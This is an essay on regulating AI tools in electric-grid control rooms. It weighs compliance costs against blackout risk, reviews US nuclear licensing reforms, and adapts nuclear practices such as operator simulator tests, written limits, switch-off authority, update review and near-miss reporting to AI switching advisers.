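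The larger benefits hoped for from AI have not yet been achieved. In 2017 DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, suggested that AI might cut Britain's electricity use by 10 per cent, but talks with the grid operator later ended without a project. That failure is poor evidence about what today's far more capable models could do, but it does show why a regulator shouldn't count a supplier's forecast of savings as a loss caused by delay. Some of the gains expected from government programmes are also still in the future. Larson reports that one aim of the Genesis Mission is to speed up the studies that new power plants need before they can connect to the grid.

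The cost of power cuts sets a very loose upper limit on what better control could save. Apt and colleagues, writing in Issues in Science and Technology, cite a 2004 Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimate that outages cost the United States between $22 billion and $135 billion a year. Interruptions of five minutes or less accounted for two-thirds of the losses, and many of these start on local lines that the high-voltage control room doesn't run. Excluding all the short interruptions leaves about $7 billion to $45 billion, which still includes losses from storm damage that no control-room tool could prevent.

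### When strict oversight pays for itself

A regulator can compare these costs with a simple rule. Strict oversight is worthwhile if

Δp × L > C + D

where Δp is the reduction in the probability of a blackout, L is the loss the blackout would cause, C is the cost of compliance, and D is the value of the benefits lost to delay.

Suppose strict oversight of a switching adviser costs a large grid operator $5 million a year for ten years, about as much as one reactor's annual fee to the NRC. It also delays the tool by one year, and the tool is worth $20 million a year. The total cost is $70 million. If the blackout would cost $6 billion, as the 2003 one did by the estimate Apt and colleagues used, oversight has to reduce its probability by

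70 million / 6 billion ≈ 1.2 percentage points

over the decade. The $20 million is an assumption, since nobody seems to have published a measured value for a tool of this kind.

Oversight can cut the chance of a blackout by 1.2 percentage points only if the tool adds at least that much. If the tool adds only one point, even perfect oversight wouldn't be worthwhile. A review that removed half the added risk would be worthwhile only if the tool added at least 2.3 points, and one that removed a quarter, only if it added at least 4.7.

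North America had large cascading blackouts in 1965, 1996 and 2003, or about one every 20 years, which implies a roughly 40 per cent chance of at least one in a decade from any cause. For one company's tool to add 1.2 percentage points, it would have to account for about 3 per cent of that total risk. This is conceivable for a tool that recommends switching across a large network, but very unlikely for one that searches old maintenance requests.

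Some of the inputs are probably too favourable to critics of strict oversight. The $6 billion is in 2003 prices, and a similar blackout today would cost more than $10 billion after inflation. That alone would lower the required reduction to about 0.7 points. The estimate also probably leaves out deaths. US agencies often value a prevented death at more than $10 million, so the 90 extra deaths in New York would add around $1 billion.

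Other inputs may be too favourable to supporters. A delay as long as Limerick's would cost $65 million in lost benefits instead of $20 million, raising the required reduction to 1.9 points. A good tool might also prevent blackouts. If it lowered the annual chance of a $6 billion blackout by 0.2 percentage points, a one-year delay would cost another $12 million in expected losses and raise the required reduction from 1.2 points to 1.4. A reviewer who considers only the harm a tool might do will overlook this cost.

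The rule leads to very different results for other tools and companies. The table illustrates this with invented figures. It assumes that a serious forecasting failure costs $100 million, since operators can usually limit the damage. For a small utility, it assumes that the tool is worth $500,000 a year and that the worst local blackout would cost $50 million. Light oversight means a one-month delay and annual compliance costs of $500,000 for the forecasting tool or $100,000 for the small utility.

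| Tool and type of oversight | Compliance over ten years | Benefits lost to delay | Loss from one failure | Required reduction, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching adviser at a large operator, strict | $50 million | $20 million | $6 billion | 1.2 |
| Forecasting tool at a large operator, strict | $50 million | $20 million | $100 million | 70 |
| Forecasting tool at a large operator, light | $5 million | $1.7 million | $100 million | 6.7 |
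| Switching adviser at a small utility, strict | $50 million | $0.5 million | $50 million | 101 (impossible) |
| Switching adviser at a small utility, light | $1 million | $0.04 million | $50 million | 2.1 |

Forecasting failures can happen several times in a decade, so the benefit of strict oversight is best measured by the expected number of failures it prevents. Strict oversight of the forecasting tool pays if it prevents at least 0.7 failures on average. That is possible if the tool fails often enough, but a company would probably do better to stop using such a tool.

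The small utility can't justify the strict programme by its own losses, because the programme costs more than the blackout. But if its mistake could start a $6 billion cascade, the required reduction falls to about 0.8 points. Most of that loss would fall on people elsewhere, so a regulator should count it even though the utility usually wouldn't include it in its own budget.

Companies can lower the cost by sharing a review. Suppose ten large operators use the same switching adviser. If each spends $5 million a year on its own programme and loses $20 million once to delay, the total over ten years is $700 million. If they share one review at $5 million a year and each spend $1 million a year on local tests and training, with the same losses to delay, the total falls to $350 million. The reduction in risk needed to justify the cost also halves. The shared review would cover the more dangerous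 tools, since a fault in a shared tool could cause several control rooms to fail together.

### The dispute over loosening nuclear regulation

The nuclear industry is also arguing about cost and delay, and both sides of the grid debate can cite that argument. The NRC is rewriting its regulations under Executive Order 14300, which President Trump issued on May 23, 2025. The order calls for decisions on new reactors within 18 months and backs its deadlines with caps on the hourly fees the agency can collect. By September 2026 the NRC had proposed nearly all the rules the order required, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*.

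Supporters say the old system was too slow. American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* says that only two reactors began operating under the previous process in nearly 40 years. Company decisions also explain much of that record. The NRC issued combined construction and operating licences for 14 reactors between 2012 and 2018, and owners finished only two of them, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Cheap natural gas, weak growth in demand and enormous construction costs discouraged companies from completing the others after the NRC had approved them.

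Congress called for Part 53, the new set of rules for advanced reactors, in a 2019 law, so the rules are not simply a product of the 2025 order. Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) reports that the agency finished them more than a year before the legal deadline. Perkins Coie's *NRC Finalizes New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework* calls Part 53's general licence for reactor operators a significant innovation. In a separate proposal for microreactors, the NRC asks for views on remote and autonomous operation, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*.

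Operator licensing may change for conventional reactors too. The July 2026 proposal left Part 55 alone, but a September one would make licensing control-room staff more flexible (Hale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*). Comments on it closed on November 9, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Refreshes Forms for Nuke Plant License Bureaucracy*. The NRC has already made smaller changes. According to its *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026), examiners now test general reactor knowledge as part of the plant's own written paper, and grade mistakes in the operating test more closely by their importance to safety. Both changes keep the principle that an outside body should examine operators.

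The clearest cost estimate is for the July proposal, which NRC officials said could save the agency and the industry as much as $1.86 billion, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). One provision would let companies change a plant without approval if numerical risk estimates show that the change increases risk only minimally. The NRC expected to issue the final rule in December, according to Marlin's *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026).

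An accident like Fukushima costs more than $100 billion. If the proposal saves $1.86 billion, it is therefore worthwhile under the break-even rule as long as it raises the chance of such an accident across the whole fleet by less than about 1.9 percentage points while the savings accrue. Severe accidents are too rare for anyone to detect a change that small from the accident record, so both sides have to argue about whether particular safeguards work.

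Inspection is one of the safeguards in dispute. NRC staff proposed cutting annualised inspection hours by 38 per cent, from 2,018 to 1,245, according to Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls*. The Commission also approved new criteria for which problems inspectors should record. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) says the criteria will produce fewer findings of very low safety significance, and that the agency's resources are moving from oversight to licensing. Inspectors will have more time for serious problems, but the NRC may lose some early warnings, because minor findings can reveal a decline before it becomes serious.

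In October 2026 the NRC also finalised a rule that lets applicants support a commercial design with evidence from government demonstration reactors, though the agency still judges the design's safety independently (Hale, 2026, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d*). In November it limited its independent committee of reactor experts, which checks the agency's work, to reviewing novel designs and significant safety matters. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) quotes the committee's chairman in support of the change.

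The fullest criticism comes from the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the technology industry. In *Fission for Algorithms*, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) argue that AI companies' demand for electricity is pressing regulators to abandon well-tested safety principles without proven replacements. They defend the rule that companies should keep radiation exposure as low as reasonably achievable, a rule the NRC later proposed to drop. They also warn that the reforms reduce the NRC's independence and that AI companies investing in nuclear suppliers create conflicts of interest.

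Guerra and Khlaaf wrote about reactors, not the grid, but one of their arguments applies to any approval process. They object to using language models to write licensing documents because the point of licensing is to reason about a plant's safety and understand it. On this view, some of the work that looks like delay is the benefit. Some of Limerick's 30 supplements may have been needless paperwork, but others may have made the engineers find or explain a weakness. Neither the number of supplements nor the length of the review shows which were useful. A grid regulator would need to record how many faults its reviews found, and how serious they were, before it could say which steps were worth keeping.

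The NRC hasn't concluded that most of its rules are unnecessary. When a separate presidential order told it to consider giving regulations expiry dates, it found it couldn't do so for most of them, either because the order didn't cover them or because it needed them to carry out its legal duties, including protecting the public. Nuclear News' *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO* reports that the few it selected were mostly ones it could do without. Critics of nuclear-style oversight for the grid can fairly cite the reforms as evidence that the NRC's requirements had become too expensive in places, but not that the agency has given up on examining operators or reviewing safety software.

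Strict oversight also carries a political risk. If demand for AI can put pressure on a nuclear regulator with 50 years of experience, it could do the same to a new programme for grid AI, whose suppliers would include some of the companies behind that pressure. Charging suppliers millions of dollars for each forecasting tool would give them a good argument for abolishing the programme, and the few tools that could cause a $6 billion blackout might then escape review too.

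## Which nuclear practices could be used for AI in grid control

A grid regulator can adopt just the nuclear practices that suit AI tools and apply them only where a failure could do serious harm. Nobody seems to have published a selection of these practices for grid control rooms, so any judgment about which to use has to draw on evidence about related subjects, such as switching software, operator training and peer review among utilities.

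A tool that recommends line switching is a good test case because it falls between a forecasting tool and an automatic controller, and a few grid companies already use one.

### How a switching tool relieves an overload

Opening one line can relieve an overload because power divides among routes according to their reactance (their opposition to alternating current), not their capacity. Suppose 480 megawatts flow between two regions over two strong lines, which can carry 500 each, and an older, shorter line that can carry 200. The short line has half the reactance of either strong line, so it takes half the power, 240 megawatts, and is overloaded. If the operator opens it, the strong lines carry 240 each. If one of them then fails, the other can carry all 480 within its limit, so the network passes the N-1 test.

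The usual alternative to switching is redispatch, in which the grid company pays some power plants to produce more and others to produce less. Congestion management cost Germany €2.9 billion in 2024, according to *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut, 2026). Switching costs almost nothing, but a large network has far too many switching combinations for a person to examine.

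TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator, uses a tool called GridOptions to search possible switching plans. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes how it recommends plans for the next day or later the same day. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports that the tool covered only eight substations, but that even simple plans could cut line congestion by 10 to 20 per cent. Planners at two European operators were evaluating a similar tool from Elia Group in May 2026. NESO, Britain's system operator, found partly developed switching optimisers in operation at 13 transmission operators, but considered the technology to be at an early stage.

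GridOptions and Elia's tool search for good plans instead of learning them from past data. Elia's program makes random changes to switching plans, keeps the promising plans, and checks the best with a full power-flow calculation. Experience with these tools helps show how operators handle switching advice, but it is poor evidence of what happens when a supplier retrains a model.

### Matching the rules to the tool

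Most positions between full nuclear oversight and the present rules imply a graded approach, with light checks for forecasts, stronger ones for switching advice, and the strictest for active control. *Cognito Framework Workbook* (Jones, Stewart and colleagues, 2026), a guide from Idaho National Laboratory, sets out a version for utilities that sorts AI uses into four levels by the consequences of failure. It rates forecasting as moderate, calculating switching sequences during an outage as high, and autonomous control at the highest level. It rates switching sequences for planned maintenance as low because staff have plenty of time to review them. The same switching tool could therefore need much stronger checks when it advises an operator with 15 minutes to act than when it helps plan next week's repairs.

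Companies using the workbook also score each use from 0 to 5 in nine categories, including loss of service, safety and cost, and add up the scores. A total of up to 15 counts as low risk, so a tool could get the maximum score for loss of service, length of outage and danger to life and still count as low risk if it scored zero in the other six categories. Such a tool would probably also score points for cost and reputation, but a regulator would do better to grade each use by its worst category.

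Oversight could have three grades. In the first, a company using a forecasting tool would record the tool's errors, tell operators about its known weaknesses, and warn them before updates. The second grade would cover tools that give switching advice or filter alarms, since a hidden alarm can be as dangerous as bad advice. The company would also have to test operators, set written limits for the tool, and have updates reviewed independently. In the third grade, for tools that control equipment, an outside body would also have to approve the limits and the backup system before the tool could be used.

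Jones and colleagues say their questions are a guide, not a compliance checklist. A regulator that made the grades binding would have to stop companies from choosing the grade that suited them. It could require a new assessment whenever a tool gained a new function, moved closer to real time, or spread to neighbouring control rooms.

### A trial that can't affect the grid

Suppose the company that runs the three lines buys a switching tool that uses a trained model. For six months the tool receives live data, but its recommendations go to engineers in another room. The manager of real-time operations signs the trial plan. The trial stops if a recommendation reaches an operator's desk or if anyone finds that the tool can send commands to equipment.

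The engineers then have to judge whether the tool's plans were any good, which is hard. *Integrated Topology and Redispatch Optimization of Real-World Power Transmission Systems using Branch-and-Benders-Cut* (2026) describes an optimiser that reduced simulated redispatch by about 7 per cent on data from German operators. The researchers couldn't fairly compare its plans with the operators' own switching, because operators may have had better forecasts by the time they acted and the model left out some of the constraints they work under. A company running a trial should therefore save the information available to the tool and the staff at the moment of every decision. Without that record, the engineers may judge a plan by information that wasn't available when it was made.

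An engineer from outside the project signs the results, and the tool goes no further if any of its plans would have left the network insecure without a warning. Requiring named people to sign is one way to address who is responsible once AI takes part in decisions, which *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence by Electric Utilities* (Slate, Parisot and colleagues, 2024) leaves open. No NERC standard prescribes these signatures, but grid companies already have people in suitable posts.

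### Simulator tests with the tool

To learn how operators will respond to the advice, which a trial of this kind can't show, the company would connect the tool to its training simulator and give each operator a mixture of good and bad recommendations. Jones and colleagues write that an AI system can fail by being unavailable, inaccurate or slow, and a test should include all three. In one scenario, the tool could recommend opening the short line when one of the strong lines is already out of service. The flows would look acceptable, since the remaining line can carry 480 megawatts, but if that line failed, the regions would be disconnected.

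NERC supports training operators on their tools, but it hasn't proposed a pass-or-fail simulator test in which the AI gives them wrong advice. The objection that an examination can't make an opaque model clearer is weaker here, because such a test measures whether operators catch dangerous advice, regardless of how well they understand the model.

The evidence on how often people follow bad advice is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without it. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks that suited their expertise, and three other studies with experts on realistic tasks found only weak bias. Certified operators may therefore be less likely to follow bad advice than Skitka's students.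 But a short experiment can't reproduce the effect of a year of good advice, so companies should repeat the test after operators have used the tool for some time.

Researchers also need larger trials than the one-person pilot at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) used a better design in its study of a simulated chemical plant, dividing 92 participants into four groups of 23, each with a different level of support. One group worked without a system for organising alarms, and another had an AI decision-support system. Separate groups avoid the problem that spoiled one of the laboratory's trials, in which the participant remembered the answer. But groups of 23 are small for measuring rare mistakes. If each person received one wrong recommendation, the trial could reliably detect only a difference of nearly 40 percentage points, such as 10 per cent of one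 group accepting it and almost half of another.

The test could also compare ways of presenting advice. GridOptions shows operators several plans with the evidence for and against each, instead of one plan to accept or reject. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* that this reduces both excessive trust and excessive distrust. One of them also helped develop GridOptions, so an independent test would be valuable.

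The main change the nuclear practice needs is to let the grid company run the test, because requiring a government examiner for every operator and every product would be slow. An outside body could approve the scenarios, much as the NRC approves examination questions that plants write. The training manager and an examiner from another grid company would sign each operator's result. An operator who accepted a dangerous plan would have to pass a new test before using the tool. If many operators failed the same scenario, the company should hold back the tool and look for a fault in its display.

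### Retesting without the tool

Operators who rely on a tool also need to prove that they can work without it. Once a year, the company would turn the tool off in the simulator and give each operator an overload to solve within the normal time. For a benchmark, Westerbeck and colleagues report that German planners typically take about 45 minutes to find switching plans by hand, while Belgian operators aim to finish in less than 30.

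Retesting guards against the loss of skill that can come from relying on a tool. Leyli-abadi and colleagues list this loss among the risks of AI in critical infrastructure. A slide by Kroposki uses a psychological model in which an experienced operator recognises a situation as similar to an earlier one, then studies a response before acting. In that model, an operator who always uses the tool may lose skill because they have few recent cases to recall. There seems to be no published measurement of how quickly grid operators lose switching skills, so any choice of interval between tests is a guess. An annual test, like the one for reactor operators, would at least start to produce the data.

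Companies may resist, especially if they hope to staff the desk with less experienced operators, some of whom would presumably fail. They could also argue that it is unfair to expect a person to match a computer. *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), a review, describes a 2016 study of PJM's network by Balasubramanian and colleagues, in which computed switching plans were better than those based on operators' knowledge and earlier studies.

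That objection is reasonable, and the pass mark should allow for it. To pass, an operator working without the tool should have to keep the grid secure, even by an expensive method such as redispatch, but not find the cheapest plan. If operators can't do this, the company can't fall back on manual operation, and the operations manager should restrict the tool until they have retrained.

Operators could also practise on ordinary shifts. Leyli-abadi and colleagues suggest letting them enter their own plans into GridOptions and compare them with the tool's. An operator who did this once a week would get about 50 extra cases a year, and the company would notice a decline in skill before the annual test.

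### Qualification for one network

Reactor operators qualify on a specific plant, and AI switching advice depends enough on the local network to justify qualifying grid operators on their own company's installation. The same product may cover eight substations at one company and hundreds at another, with different gaps in coverage and different time limits. Operators need to know which parts of their own network the product leaves out.

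Requiring a full personal licence for each network would make it hard for companies to borrow or hire staff. Operators could instead keep their portable NERC certificate and add a short endorsement for the tool and the network. NERC's training standard already requires employers to verify that operators can perform local tasks, so the endorsement would mainly add an outside check and require verification before first use of the tool instead of within six months. The training manager could sign the endorsement together with the simulator result. An operator who moved to a company with the same product would need to learn only the local differences.

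### Written limits on use

A switching tool could have a shorter version of a reactor's technical specifications, stating where, when and with what data operators may use it. For the three lines, the specifications might forbid opening the short line unless both strong lines are in service, require measurements less than five minutes old, and allow no more than two switching actions at a time. A senior executive would sign the limits, and the reliability coordinator would receive a copy. If conditions went outside the limits, the tool would have to stop giving recommendations and show the operator the reason.

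Some limits could be based on what a tool doesn't check. Elia's program tests flows and the loss of single components, but leaves short circuits and dynamic stability (whether generators stay in step after a disturbance) to the operators. Its developers aimed for a result within 15 minutes partly so that operators would have time for those studies. A written limit could require the studies before operators carry out a plan, so that they aren't skipped on a busy day.

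A company can set other limits by testing how well a plan works when the forecast is wrong. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) describes a test of AI switching plans in four scenarios that differed from the expected conditions. More than 75 per cent of the plans still reduced congestion, but some were volatile enough that the researchers advised avoiding them. The scenarios were arbitrary, so the percentage doesn't apply to a real network, but a company could use the same method to rerun each plan with higher demand and less wind, and reject any plan that made matters worse.

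Operators know many constraints that are not written down. In *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026) showed proposed switching plans to operators and asked, "would you switch this topology, and if not why?" They turned the answers into rules for the software. Drafting limits this way takes little work. It also helps separate unsafe plans from those that are only a nuisance. The German operators made this distinction when they found some plausible plans not worth the effort.

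The best objection to written limits is that operators may lose the tool when they most need help, because a storm is likely to push conditions outside what the company has tested. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe a proposal by Marot and others that would reduce this problem. An AI agent would warn operators in advance when it has little confidence in its next actions, giving them time to prepare their own plan.

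Limits on AI use also need expiry dates. In early 2024, Slate and colleagues urged caution about using generative AI for critical decisions close to real time. AI has improved a lot since then, so a company that wrote this advice into its limits should test whether it still holds. Grid operators already work within written limits on voltage and power flow, so the practice of setting written limits would need little adaptation.

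### Authority to switch the tool off

Any certified operator on the control desk should be able to turn off the AI tool without asking a manager, and should not have to justify the decision until the shift ends. The EU's AI Act already requires high-risk systems to allow something like this, and Jones and colleagues ask whether operators can take over without restarting the system. The idea faces little organised opposition, but operators may hesitate to turn the tool off if they expect managers to complain about the cost.

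A rough calculation suggests that turning off a switching tool would cost little. Germany's €2.9 billion for 2024 is about €330,000 an hour. If the tool reduced that by 7 per cent, the figure for simulated redispatch, turning it off across the country for an hour would cost about €23,000 on average. It would cost more on a windy day and much less if only one company turned it off. Managers can afford to turn the tool off many times unnecessarily to prevent one serious blackout.

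Operators can easily switch off a tool that only gives advice, provided they have kept the skills to continue without it. Switching off an AI controller is harder, because if it is holding the voltage steady across a region, suddenly removing it could cause the disturbance the operator wants to prevent. Jones and colleagues suggest that a system might fall back on conservative fixed rules instead of stopping. The company should test that handover on a simulator before the controller goes into service, and operators should practise it. With that addition, the nuclear principle that the crew can take over would also work well for AI in grid control.

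### Review before an update

After a year of limited use, the supplier of the switching tool offers version 2. Version 1 counted a repaired line as back in service only when the control room confirmed it. Version 2 uses the planned finish time of the repair so that it can prepare recommendations earlier.

Under a rule modelled on nuclear change control, the supplier would have to document what had changed in each update. An engineer who didn't help choose the tool would then run the old and new versions on past cases and examine every difference. Jones and colleagues ask utilities what testing they do before an update and who has authority to approve it, but let the utilities decide the answers. Suppliers and companies can fairly object that a full review of every release would leave them using old software.

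The review could depend on what changed. Routine data, such as today's demand, would need only automatic checks. New model weights or code would have to pass the replay and a set of difficult invented cases. If an update gave the tool a new role or relaxed its written limits, the company would have to repeat the operator tests and get outside approval. Companies that shared a tool could share most of the review, with each adding cases from its own network.

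Faster updates are easier to accept when a tool can do only a few things. TenneT's developers restricted the first version of GridOptions so that they could develop and release it quickly, according to Leyli-abadi and colleagues. A regulator could similarly apply lighter reviews to suppliers' tools that can recommend only a short list of well-studied actions.

In the example, version 2 passes. The engineer signs the test report, the operations manager signs the release, and the old version stays installed as a backup. Either person could have stopped the update if version 2 had recommended an insecure plan in any past case. But the company had archived only the final, corrected versions of its maintenance schedules. Every repair in the archive therefore ended exactly on schedule, and the replay couldn't reveal version 2's weakness.

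### Reporting errors and near misses

Three weeks later, a crew is repairing one of the strong lines. The work is scheduled to finish at 14:00, when the transfer between the regions is due to rise to 480 megawatts, but the crew is running late. At 13:50 the tool recommends opening the short line at 14:00. The plan passes the simulation because the simulation uses the same schedule. The operator sees on the display that the strong line is still out, rejects the plan, and holds the transfer at 200 megawatts, the most the short line could carry alone if the other strong line failed. Power plants in the receiving region have to supply the other 280 megawatts.

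Nothing has gone wrong on the grid, and the company has broken no reliability standard. NERC requires companies to report certain serious events, such as large losses of customer demand, but a rejected recommendation isn't one of them. But the same fault may be present at every other company using version 2, and the next operator may not look at the display.

A near-miss system for AI tools would need a definition that covers such cases. It could include:

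- dangerous advice that an operator rejected
- dangerous advice that an operator followed without causing harm
- a failure to warn about a problem that the tool should have detected.

Each report would give the tool's version, the data it received, its recommendation, what the operator did, and how someone discovered the error. Companies should also report when operators rejected good advice, because these cases can reveal a confusing display or a crew that no longer trusts the tool.

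Companies are unlikely to report freely to the body that can fine them. In *The quest for continuous improvement* (Cusack 2023), an article from the North Dakota cooperative Minnkota, John Loftis of NATF says that as reliability standards became mandatory, people stopped discussing problems with other companies because they feared being found noncompliant. Loftis has a stake in this account because large utilities created NATF in response to the problem, but it fits the warnings that FERC received in 2005.

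Underreporting would be a serious problem for rare errors. Suppose 70 companies used the same tool and it made about 13 dangerous errors a year across all of them. If fear led the companies to report only one in five, the reporting system would receive two or three reports a year, and a pattern that might have emerged within months could take years to appear.

NASA collects confidential safety reports from American pilots, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. A similar system for grid AI could send reports to NATF or another body that can't impose fines. The protection shouldn't cover deliberate violations or false statements, and a company that broke a standard would still have to tell NERC separately. NERC could investigate the event using the company's own records, but couldn't demand the confidential report.

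Nuclear plants share information about incidents privately through INPO and report a defined list of events publicly to the NRC. Grid companies could do the same, with a public report required whenever AI advice contributed to a loss of supply or equipment damage. Without the public reports, a confidential system could hide a dangerous product from the public and from companies considering buying it.

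Suppliers may object that reports would expose trade secrets, and grid companies have to protect details of their networks. Slate and colleagues recommend realistic open benchmarks, which are shared test cases that let researchers develop tools without confidential data. Their aim was to support innovation, but the same method could turn near misses into tests. For example, the late repair could be recreated on an invented network, and the next version of every supplier's system would have to handle it.

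In the example, the operator files the report before the end of the shift, and the shift supervisor signs an order that takes version 2 out of use. The company returns to version 1 that evening. Within a day, the reporting body warns the tool's other users without naming the company. Version 2 can return only after the supplier corrects it, the independent engineer tests it on schedules as they stood at the time, and the operations manager signs again. If another company reports the same fault after the correction, the reporting body asks all users to suspend the tool. NERC would need a new rule to make that request binding.

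### Peer review

Visiting operators could check whether the written arrangements work in practice, for example by reading a sample of rejected recommendations. NATF's methods suit this well, and the company can invite reviewers without a new regulator.

The present timetable for reviews by the North American Transmission Forum (NATF) is too slow for software. Minnkota joined NATF in 2015, gained approval for a review in 2019 and hosted it in June 2023. If a supplier released a version every month, about 48 could appear in the four years between approval and visit. Nearly 50 reviewers and NATF staff spent four days covering nine areas, including cyber-security and tree trimming. Cusack reports that visitors and hosts valued the exchange, but the article appeared on the company's own site and includes no measure of whether reliability improved.

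A shorter review would be more useful, with three or four people assessing a tool within a few months of its introduction and then every two years. The reviewers should include an operator who uses the same product elsewhere. Their report could stay confidential, but the executive who signed the tool's written limits should have to answer each recommendation. If reviewers found an immediate danger, they would ask that executive to suspend the tool, but they couldn't force the company to comply.

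### Resident government inspectors

The NRC's resident inspectors observe a plant's daily work and can follow a problem from the control room to the maintenance workshop. FERC raised a similar idea for the grid in 2005, and the use of AI is only a limited reason to revive it.

An inspector in a control room would rarely see a tool make a dangerous mistake. If one occurred every five and a half years and the inspector was present for 40 of the 168 hours in a week, the inspector would see one about every 23 years. The tool's log would contain every such mistake. An inspector could learn from staff whether managers discourage them from rejecting the tool's advice, but peer reviewers and unannounced visits could uncover much of that at lower cost.

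Divided jurisdiction would also complicate federal inspection in the United States. Slate and colleagues explain that FERC regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales, while states regulate their internal markets. A control room may run both high-voltage and local lines, so a federal inspector might have clear authority over only some of an AI tool's recommendations.

Government inspection is still useful as a backup to peer review, as the NRC's findings in the 1990s suggest. FERC or NERC could have the right to read the logs of switching tools at any time and to send inspectors without notice. They could also station someone in a control room for the first months of active control, or after a serious failure. For the switching tool in the example, an inspector would review the near miss, the signatures and the correction. The inspector could order the tool out of service if the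 company had ignored its own limits, but wouldn't have to approve each recommendation.

| Nuclear practice | Verdict | Main change for grid AI | Where to apply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator tests with the tool, including its failure | Transferable with changes | Employer runs the test, using wrong advice that an outside body has approved | Switching advice, alarm filters, active control |
| Periodic retesting without the tool | Transferable with changes | Operator must keep the grid secure, but need not match the tool's cost savings | Switching advice, alarm filters, active control |
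| Site-specific qualification | Transferable with changes | Short endorsement on a portable certificate instead of a new licence | Switching advice, active control |
| Written limits on use | Transferable | Expiry dates, and limits drawn partly from operators' objections | All tools, with simple limits for forecasts |
| Authority to switch the tool off | Transferable | Tested handover to fixed rules for active control | All tools |
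| Review before model updates | Transferable with changes | Depth depends on the change, and companies share the work | All tools, with only a notice and basic checks for forecasts |
| Shared reporting of errors and near misses | Transferable with changes | Confidential reports go to a body that can't impose fines | All tools, with priority for shared ones |
| Peer review | Transferable with changes | Smaller and much more frequent visits | Switching advice, alarm filters, active control |
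| Resident government inspectors | Poorly suited | Access to logs, unannounced visits and temporary postings instead | Temporary postings for active control or after a serious failure |
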